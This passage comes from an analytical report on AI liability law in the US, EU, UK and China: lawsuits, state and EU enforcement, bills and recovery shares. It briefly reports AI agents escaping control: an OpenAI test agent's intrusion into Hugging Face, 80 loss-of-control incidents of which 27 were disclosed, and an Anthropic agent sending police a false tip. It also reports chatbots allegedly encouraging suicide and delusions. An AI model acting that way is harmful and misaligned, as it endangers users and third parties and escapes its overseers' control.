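American plaintiffs have contingency fees, discovery, juries and punitive damages on their side, so if lawsuits make AI developers more careful anywhere, they should do so in the United States. But chatbots raise legal questions that Ford and Merck never faced, such as whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot says. Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, whether other federal law protects its output, whether it caused a user's suicide or crime, and how much of the blame belongs to the user. The answers largely determine s, the share of claims that succeed, and through it the recovery share r.

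### Whether a chatbot is a product

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations.

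The distinction comes from older cases about books. In 1991 a federal appeal court rejected a suit by two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court said aeronautical charts were different because a pilot uses one like a compass. A chatbot resembles both a book and a chart. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT that allegedly led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. OpenAI could answer that the harm came only from words. The pastor could reply that OpenAI chose to train a model that answers medical questions, and that this is a design choice.

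Few courts had considered whether software is a product before Garcia's case. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted in 2024 that most of those courts had said it was not, unless it formed part of a physical product. Classifying software as a product affects the standard of care less than it might seem, because product liability claims about design and warnings already resemble negligence claims. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

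The label matters more for who pays. Product law reaches companies that supply a faulty component, and Conway let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied one. For a family suing a startup, a second defendant with Google's money can raise r from almost nothing to the full loss. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy less than two years after Garcia sued.

### Section 230 and free speech

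Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from suits over what other people post on them. Social media companies have relied on it for decades. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer has trouble arguing that someone else provided them. Courts have rejected the defense for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The protection already had limits. In 2021, after a fatal high-speed crash, a federal appeals court let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed users' speed, because they objected to the company's own design.

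The free speech defense is less settled. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote. Conway was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. The case settled before any appeal court could rule, so other judges are free to disagree. They have precedents for doing so, such as a 1988 decision in which a California appeal court rejected a suit by parents who blamed their son's suicide on an Ozzy Osbourne song. But judges have a reason to treat chatbots differently, because a chatbot, unlike a song, answers one person and can respond to signs of distress.

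### Who caused the harm

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, not as a death legally caused by a defendant's carelessness. They make exceptions, mainly where the defendant could foresee the suicide and had a duty to prevent it, as a hospital does for a patient.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, claims defective design, inadequate warnings, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI answered that Adam had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. His parents say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If a jury believes them, the company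 will struggle to argue that the death was unforeseeable.

Plaintiffs have a harder time holding a developer liable for a crime because another person chose to commit it. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to clear a defendant that could not have foreseen the misuse. They expect states to disagree about liability for AI as they have about gun makers' liability for shootings. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter. OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

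That defense is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI staff had reviewed the shooter's account. California therapists have had a duty since 1976 to protect people their patients threaten, and the families could ask a court to extend a similar duty to OpenAI. But the contrast between the two shootings creates a bad incentive, because a developer that reviews fewer conversations learns of fewer threats and so has fewer chances to fail in a duty to warn.

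The user's own conduct can also reduce or eliminate an award. Suppose a death costs a family $10 million and a jury puts 60% of the blame on the user and 40% on the developer. In California the family collects $4 million, because the state reduces awards in proportion to fault. In Florida, which changed its law in 2023, a plaintiff who is more than half to blame generally collects nothing. The same verdict therefore gives an r of 0.4 in California and zero in Florida, a larger difference than many of those between countries.

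### The private suits

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, so other developers cannot tell how much a teenager's death is likely to cost them. The settlement therefore deters those developers less than it deters the companies that paid.

Suits against OpenAI have multiplied since Raine's. Stan counted more than 20 by June 2026. One plaintiff with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In another suit, the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself in 2025 says that ChatGPT had fed his belief that she was spying on him.

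In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that helped bring the first cases against Character.AI, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His lawyers stress that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. They may be doing so because OpenAI relied on Adam Raine's history in its defense. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived what they call AI-induced psychosis.

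The group expects these cases to join *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a proceeding that coordinates many of the California suits. The claims mostly concern GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. As in the mass litigation over medical devices, lawyers who share evidence can afford to take more cases, which raises the claiming share c. The proceeding was still gaining plaintiffs in October, more than a year after the Raines sued.

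A lawsuit with a named victim can still fail. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and Walters could not show that he had lost anything.

### The states

State attorneys general can avoid some of these difficulties. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and mass shootings, and he wants to hold Altman personally liable. Stan puts the potential penalties in the billions of dollars.

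On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own states' courts. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI told people, particularly parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Their examples range from encouragement of suicide to poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

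It should be easier to prove that OpenAI misled consumers than that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Section 230 and free speech are also weaker defenses against claims about a company's own marketing. But the cheapest way for a developer to avoid a suit over misleading marketing is to promise less, which weakens the suit's deterrent effect. Tesla responded to a similar threat in California by dropping the name "Autopilot" from its marketing.

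Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026 gives some idea of how long the suits against OpenAI could take. The settlement concerned teenagers and social media, and according to Bernard and Hendrix, many of the new claims against OpenAI resemble the ones Meta settled. More than 40 states had begun suing Meta in October 2023, almost three years earlier. At that pace, the October suits against OpenAI would end around August 2029, and by then OpenAI will have replaced the models at issue several times.

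Stan reports $375 million in social media verdicts. If each of the nine states won that much from OpenAI, the company would owe about $3.4 billion, less than the $4.85 billion that Merck paid over Vioxx.

A tenth state, California, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the intrusion into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

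California is seeking $2,500 for each violation from each of two defendants, along with any profits from the violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it instead counted each misleading message to the public, they would be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 misleading communications.

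The state also seeks an order to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Such a claim does not require an injured customer, so it could cover dangers inside a developer's laboratory, which product liability does not. States have had mixed results with public nuisance claims. Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million award over opioids in 2021.

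### Bills to make suing easier

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that strict liability gained support after further accidents with agents. In October Anthropic revealed that one of its research agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn also gives the objections that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and could push developers into their customers' lines of business, presumably because a developer that pays for its customers' mistakes would rather control the whole service.

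The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft deals with harm from AI agents, so it could help companies in Hugging Face's position. On the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

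The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written a model product liability bill for states. The institute argues that courts are inconsistent in applying rules for tangible goods to software, and that only developers can see the training data and test results that show whether a model is safe. It also objects that developers use contracts to pass liability to their business customers.

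A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes and void any contract that makes others cover the developers' liability costs. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue, and developers could not force them into arbitration. Developers can adjust their fees to compensate for the ban on such contracts, so it would matter mainly when the customer is a startup with no money.

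### Bills to limit suits

OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois in the spring of 2026 (Munis, 2026). OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would protect frontier developers from suits over "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, if they had published safety reports. The protection would not cover harm that a company caused intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Elena Gurevich, an AI lawyer quoted in PPC Land, called the bill a safe harbor that reduces liability to "compliance rituals".

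The bill would weaken deterrence most for harms that a developer could pay for in full. A developer with $500 billion in assets could pay for all the damage from a $2 billion cyberattack, so ordinary negligence law gives it a strong reason to prevent one. Under the bill, r for that attack would fall to zero unless the victims could prove recklessness. For a $10 trillion disaster, r would change much less, because the developer's assets already limit it to 0.05.

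OpenAI argues for a single national standard, saying that differing state rules would slow American developers and help their rivals. Until Congress acts, it wants states to pass matching laws. In June it published a federal blueprint. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the blueprint's central idea as "reverse federalism", under which Congress would adopt recent and pending state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and both leave enforcement to officials. Adopting them nationally would give plaintiffs more evidence but no new right to sue.

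Congress could go further and preempt state claims, as it did for the riskiest medical devices. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed pause on state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a narrower framework, which recommends that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models (Tran 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). A law based on that recommendation would probably end the Florida State University case. Suits like the Raines' would have a better chance of surviving, because they concern ChatGPT's conversations with the person who died.

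In September, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, told developers who wanted a slowdown to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. His argument fits badly with the framework, because if product liability is a reason not to regulate, narrowing it weakens that reason.

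### Dean Ball's case against relying on tort law

Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, gives a fuller argument against lawsuits in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Ball observes that innovation has often flourished where the law limited liability, as with rocket launches, cell towers and Covid vaccines. Judges and legal scholars created strict liability largely without legislative votes, so developers could suddenly face enormous costs. Ball compares the system to a casino where a few lucky people win large sums. He also thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

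Ball does not want to leave developers free of responsibility, and expects courts to abandon that position anyway. One alternative is a regulator whose approval would protect companies from suits. Another is a set of industry practices that would protect companies that follow them. Ball prefers a contract that AI systems negotiate for each business customer, with more generous terms for a florist than for a hospital. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims.

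The record of lawsuits over older products supports the casino comparison, since similar crashes or injuries have led to awards ranging from nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars. It gives less support to immunity. After Congress limited suits over childhood vaccines in 1986, production rose but the development of new vaccines hardly changed. Contracts work best between parties that can bargain, and the people shot in Florida had no contract with OpenAI. Ball suggests that contracts could include payments to outsiders, but a developer and its customer have little reason to agree to such payments unless the law requires it.

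### Which harms the suits will make expensive

A plaintiff has to win on every contested question, so moderate doubts about each can produce a low r. Suppose a family suing over a child's suicide has a 90% chance of persuading the court that product liability or negligence law applies, an 80% chance of defeating Section 230 and free speech defenses, and a 50% chance of winning on causation and blame. Its overall chance of winning is then 36%. The table uses this and other invented figures to compare three harms, and leaves out legal costs. For the shooting, the chance of winning on causation falls to 20%.

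| Harm | Share of victims who claim | Chance of winning | r without punitive damages | r if punitive damages triple the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's suicide after chatbot conversations | 50% | 36% | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Shooting by a user | 50% | 14% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Fraud that the victim cannot trace to AI | 1% | 36% | 0.004 | 0.01 |

Only the suicide case reaches 0.5, the level at which a maker takes the $2 million precaution from the first section, and it does so only with punitive damages. The real figures could be quite different, but their order is unlikely to change.

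American suits should therefore push developers to spend more on protecting consumers whom a court can identify, such as children, people in a mental health crisis and people who ask for medical advice. Developers can reduce harm to these users through training, age checks and monitoring, so the spending would lower their legal bills. Victims also have better evidence than Vioxx users did, because a chatbot's messages to a teenager are often still on the family's computer.

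The suits will do much less about thinly spread harms, such as election interference or slightly bad tax advice for millions of people. They also give developers little reason to look for dangerous abilities that have not yet hurt anyone, or to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt them. California's nuisance suit is the main exception, and its effect depends on whether judges accept an unusual use of an old doctrine.

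The prediction holds only if appeals courts allow some claims like Garcia's, Congress does not preempt them, and some cases end in large verdicts or public settlements. A developer that expects every case to end in a small, secret payment has little reason to spend more on safety.

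## The European Union and the United Kingdom

Europe's liability rules for AI will soon favor injured people more than most American states' rules do, but Europeans seldom sue over products. From December 9, 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive, makes AI developers strictly liable for defects. Each member state must write the new directive into its own law. The directive's effect on developers depends on how much it raises the recovery share r, and the 1985 directive hardly changed how often people sued.

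### What counts as a product and as harm

The new directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and it names AI systems among its examples. A free chatbot is covered if a company supplies it in the course of business. The developer is liable if someone is harmed because the product is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. That standard covers foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as misuse by children, and a warning alone cannot make a dangerous product safe. A developer whose system can behave unexpectedly remains liable for harm this behavior causes.

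Under the directive, information is not a product, so the dispute over chatbots in American courts could also arise in the EU. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled against an Austrian woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her painful foot for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could cite that case when its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The patient could reply that the directive explicitly covers AI systems and that the complaint is about how the developer built the chatbot.

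The directive limits who can claim and for what.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognized psychological damage | Yes |
| Damage to a home or car | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for work |
| Destroyed family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them for free |
| Money lost through a bad trade or a fraud | No |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy | No |
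| A company's costs after a cyberattack | No |

The exclusion of financial loss matters most for AI agents, which can spend their users' money. In October JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A customer in Europe could not recover such losses under the directive. Hugging Face could not claim under it either, because only people can.

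### Proof and defendants

A claimant must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and to compile new documents that explain it. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, so it is much narrower than American discovery. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

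The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. In cases too complex for the claimant to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI works inside. This could make a large difference in Germany, where a judge must normally be almost certain of a fact. It would matter less in a country where claimants already need to show only that a fact is more likely than not. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

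The directive also weakens a reason for not testing. A developer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, but its own ignorance is no excuse. It therefore gains little by not looking for a flaw that others could have found. A developer that does find a flaw does not risk American-style punitive damages for having known about it. Test results can still help a claimant prove the defect, so some incentive to avoid testing remains. Under another provision, an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This should reduce the fear that seems to lead American device makers to delay redesigns while patients are suing them.

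Someone else's wrongdoing does not reduce the developer's liability. If an attacker exploits a security flaw that made a product defective, the victim can collect the full amount from the developer. If a startup builds a defective model into a medical assistant, the patient can sue both the startup and the model's developer, and can still seek compensation from the developer if the startup goes bankrupt.

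For products from outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. A cloud service may have no importer, but the EU's AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative. If courts treat this representative as an authorized representative under the directive, Europeans could sue a local defendant over an American or Chinese model. The representative may have few assets, so the main benefit could be that a suit is easier to start.

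Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier is not acting commercially. It is unclear whether a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers meets that condition. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian business owner about to start testing a first app for other users, suspects in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the business purpose will matter more than the weights being free. If the developer is exempt, a company that puts the developer's model into a product is liable for the model's defects instead.

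### Which states are ready

In late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed the national laws the directive requires, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, and the government published it on October 27. Austria had only a ministry draft five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reports.

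A person hurt in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. The old national law applies, although judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after December 8. A chatbot released in November stays under the old rules unless its developer later modifies it substantially. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss therefore expects that court decisions will take some time to clarify the rules.

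National laws will differ even though the directive mostly forbids stricter or looser rules. Finland will hold makers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany will still excuse makers of most products from liability for such defects. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may lead claimants to shop for a favorable court. The benefit to them would be limited, because under Rome II the law of the victim's own country usually applies wherever in the EU the case is heard. The choice of court would mostly affect procedure, such as how much evidence the developer must disclose.

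### What would make more people sue

The directive mainly raises the share of claims that succeed. It has only an indirect effect on the share of injured people who claim, because it leaves legal fees to national law. In most of Europe the loser pays both sides' costs.

Suppose a German man suffers €10,000 of harm after following a chatbot's advice, and the lawyers, the court and an expert on AI would cost €25,000, which the loser would pay. With a 60% chance of winning, he would lose €4,000 on average by suing (0.6 × €10,000 − 0.4 × €25,000). If the new presumptions raise his chance to 80%, he would gain €3,000 on average. But he would still have a one in five chance of owing €25,000, and many people would not take that risk. An American with a contingency fee lawyer would risk little. Many German households have legal expenses insurance, which removes the risk if the policy covers the case.

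Collective actions move the risk of suing from the victims to an organization. A 2020 EU directive requires every member state to let approved bodies, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of many consumers for compensation or an order to stop the unlawful conduct. Dutch actions include residents of the Netherlands unless they opt out, while Germans must sign up. The directive covers product liability, and the AI Act added its own rules to the list of laws that these bodies can enforce.

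The organization then needs funding, and Germany lets an outside funder take no more than 10% of what the defendant pays. Suppose 1,000 people each claim €10,000 and losing the case would cost €2 million. A funder with a 60% chance of winning up to €1 million and a 40% chance of losing €2 million would lose at least €200,000 on average, so it would refuse. If it could take 25%, it would gain up to €700,000 on average and might accept.

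DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, told lawmakers that allowing collective suits over products, together with outside funding, would put Germany at a disadvantage. It also predicts in *Product liability extended* that people will become more willing to sue. DIHK was lobbying against parts of the law, but some increase is plausible. Collective actions work best when the claims are alike, as when a faulty update deletes thousands of people's photos. Cases involving suicide or bad medical advice differ too much from one victim to the next, so they will probably still be brought individually.

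The level of awards may limit r more than legal fees do. The European Parliament and Council left the calculation of damages to national law, including any payment for pain and suffering. German courts typically award a close relative around €10,000 for grief. English law sets bereavement damages at £15,120 and allows them for only a few relationships, such as the parents of a child under 18. The directive forbids a cap on a company's liability, so Germany had to drop its €85 million limit, but few cases would ever have reached it.

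### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a second directive in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that require proof of fault. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* records. It could have helped companies and victims of discrimination, whom the product directive leaves out. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

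The withdrawal became controversial again after the agent intrusions of summer 2026. In a debate on October 22, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring back the proposal. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

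Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. But Axel Voss, a German member of the same group, has also said that the recent incidents exposed gaps in the law, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

The charger comparison supports the product directive, which already covers people injured by a defective AI system, better than it supports the law van Sparrentak wants. Her point about testing is stronger, because the victim may be a company that never bought anything. But the withdrawn proposal might not have helped such a company, because it dealt with proof and left each country to decide which losses count. French law generally provides compensation for financial loss caused by someone's fault. German negligence law usually does not, so easier proof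 would not have given a German company a claim it lacked. Kokalari's answer, the AI Act, allows penalties against developers but does not provide compensation for victims.

### Officials in place of plaintiffs

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including harmful manipulation, and sets conditions for risky ones such as sorting job applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The Act also imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

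The Office can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order its developer to fix, restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a court, it can act before anyone is injured or sues. This makes it useful against harms that lawsuits deter poorly, such as disasters larger than a developer could pay for.

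The power to block sales may matter more than the fine. For a developer that earns $50 billion a year, $10 billion of it in the EU, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. Exclusion from the EU for a year would cost about $10 billion, as much as the six-month delay in the earlier disaster example. The threat would have to be credible, though, and European businesses that depend on the model would object.

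About three weeks after receiving its powers, the Commission asked several developers, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, how they were complying. By October it was also looking into the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Jahangir reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Voss complains that enforcement is too weak to make companies guard against losing control of their models.

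The Act's duties mostly apply to models on the EU market, but the agent that broke into Hugging Face was running in OpenAI's own tests. Scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies use internally in Europe. European regulators also have a mixed record. Their rules seem to have made cars safer for pedestrians, but PIP's fraudulent breast implants were certified under their system for medical devices.

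Public enforcement and private lawsuits could reinforce each other. If a court accepts the AI Act's duties as mandatory safety rules, a developer that breaks them would face a presumption of defect in a product liability suit. A single finding by the AI Office could then help thousands of claimants who could not have afforded their own investigation.

### German courts and British law

False statements about people fall outside the product directive, but German courts already act on them. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated xAI as responsible for what Grok posted. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes courts in Germany, China and the United States as increasingly holding providers responsible for managing such errors.

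Campact did better than Mark Walters, the radio host who lost in Georgia, partly because a German claimant can obtain an order to stop a false claim without proving a financial loss. Such an order gives a developer less reason to improve its model than damages would. xAI could comply by blocking the one false claim, even if its chatbot remained just as likely to invent others.

The United Kingdom kept its version of the 1985 rules when it left the EU. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, so it probably does not cover a chatbot that people use over the internet, and an injured person in London would have to prove negligence. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, began a review of whether the Act suits digital products and AI. Northern Ireland, which still follows some EU product rules, has to apply the new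 directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. A chatbot could therefore count as a product there even if it does not in London.

English procedure is more favourable to claimants than it was when the Vioxx cases collapsed. Since 2013, people who lose an injury claim have usually not had to pay the defendant's legal costs. But large group cases still need outside funding, and in 2023 a UK Supreme Court ruling made many funding agreements unenforceable. The government has promised to reverse that ruling. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's enforcement powers, so a change in product law would matter more there than in the EU.

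### How developers are likely to respond

European lawsuits will probably add little to developers' safety spending before about 2030. In the example of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, the invented American figures gave an r of 0.18 without punitive damages. If the presumptions in Europe gave families a 50% chance of winning, but only 20% of them claimed and awards covered 30% of the harm, r would be 0.03. Even if every family claimed and won, r would reach only 0.3, below the 0.5 threshold in the first section's example, so stricter liability could not close the gap unless awards also rose.

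Injuries that need lifelong care are a more likely exception, because European courts generally award the full cost of care. If half the victims claimed, 60% of them won and awards covered 90% of the harm, r would be 0.27. A developer with many European users would take that into account, particularly if American suits had already brought it close to taking a precaution.

The AI Office will probably have more influence, mainly on tests, incident reports and security at the few companies with the most capable models. That depends on whether it is willing to fine a large developer or issue an order against one, despite American objections and its own limited staff. If it only sends requests for information, developers will learn to answer them and change little else.

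Lawsuits would have more effect on developers' safety investment if consumer groups found funding for a large case, courts freely applied the directive's presumptions of defect and causation, and the first judgments awarded substantial sums. The directive requires states to publish final appeal judgments, so other developers would learn of a large award, whereas Character.AI's settlements were secret. In Britain, Parliament would first have to include software in the legal definition of a product.

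## China, Japan and South Korea

Officials are even more likely to outweigh plaintiffs in China, Japan and South Korea than in Europe, because private injury suits have had little influence in the three Asian countries and the state usually acts first. They test premise 3 from the opposite direction, by showing how much safety spending officials can produce with little help from lawsuits, and which harms officials overlook.

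Chinese courts took in 37.486 million cases in 2025, according to the annual report of the Supreme People's Court, 最高人民法院 (2026). That is about 2,670 for every 100,000 people, although the count includes criminal trials and efforts to enforce earlier judgments. But China has mostly lacked suits like those Johnson & Johnson and Merck faced in America, in which thousands of injured people pursue one company.

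### Poisoned milk

In 2008 Chinese parents learned that suppliers had been adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to milk to make it look richer in protein. Infant formula made from the milk sickened about 300,000 children, many of them with kidney stones, and killed at least six. Sanlu, the company at the center of the scandal, had received complaints since late 2007. It told city officials at the start of August 2008, but the public heard nothing until September, after the Beijing Olympics.

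Twenty-two dairy companies paid about 1.1 billion yuan into a compensation scheme. A family received 2,000 yuan (about $290) for a milder illness, 30,000 yuan for a serious one and 200,000 yuan for a death. Courts at first refused the families' suits and later accepted only a few. A court sentenced Zhao Lianhai, a father who had organized other parents, to two and a half years in prison. Chinese rules also barred lawyers from charging contingency fees in mass cases, so they could not combine thousands of small claims as American lawyers do.

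If the average harm was 50,000 yuan per child, the industry's recovery share r under the scheme was about 0.07. Criminal punishment was much harsher than the civil courts' response. China executed two men for their part in the scandal and sentenced Sanlu's chairwoman to life in prison. Punishing managers personally can deter them even when their company is heading for bankruptcy, as Sanlu was. But regulators had earlier exempted Sanlu's products from the routine inspections that were supposed to make lawsuits unnecessary. A suit by one of the first families to complain might have exposed the danger months earlier, as a suit exposed the danger of General Motors' ignition switch.

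Ten years later, inspectors acting on a tip found that the vaccine maker Changchun Changsheng had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine. Officials imposed penalties of 9.1 billion yuan, more than eight times the size of the milk scheme, and the company went bankrupt. Penalties that large can deter companies as effectively as damages, but only if companies expect officials to discover violations and act on them.

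### Fault as the starting point

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, known as the Opinion. According to the court's announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), it is the first such document from any country's highest court. The Opinion guides judges in applying existing statutes and carries considerable practical authority, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. It does not create new law, and China has no comprehensive AI law.

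Under article 3, a person harmed by AI must prove fault unless a statute expressly imposes strict liability or presumes fault. Judges consider how people use the system, its autonomy and transparency, and how serious and widespread its risks are. They also compare the precautions the developer and provider took with what was technically possible, and consider how well the user could have foreseen and controlled the harm. Article 2 requires them to consider differences between general and specialized models and between open and closed ones. According to Zhao, the court chose fault because heavy liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young.

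These factors resemble the Hand formula without the numbers. A developer that takes an affordable precaution improves its position in court, but it cannot tell in advance how much care is enough. Proof is the bigger obstacle, because China has nothing like American discovery. According to Zhao, courts may require a developer to produce its training records in copyright cases, but a family suing over a child's suicide might still struggle to obtain the developer's test results.

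Article 7 covers chatbots that damage someone's reputation or privacy. The provider becomes liable if it does not promptly take steps, such as stopping the false output, after the victim notifies it. The notice must include initial evidence and the victim's real identity. A user who deliberately induces the output is also liable.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people that a shopkeeper was convicted of fraud. She loses 80,000 yuan of business before she finds out and another 20,000 yuan in the week after she complains. A provider that blocks the claim on the day of the complaint owes nothing. One that waits a week may owe 20,000 yuan, a fifth of her loss, so r is at most 0.2. The provider can therefore reduce its liability by handling complaints faster, but making the model more truthful would hardly change it.

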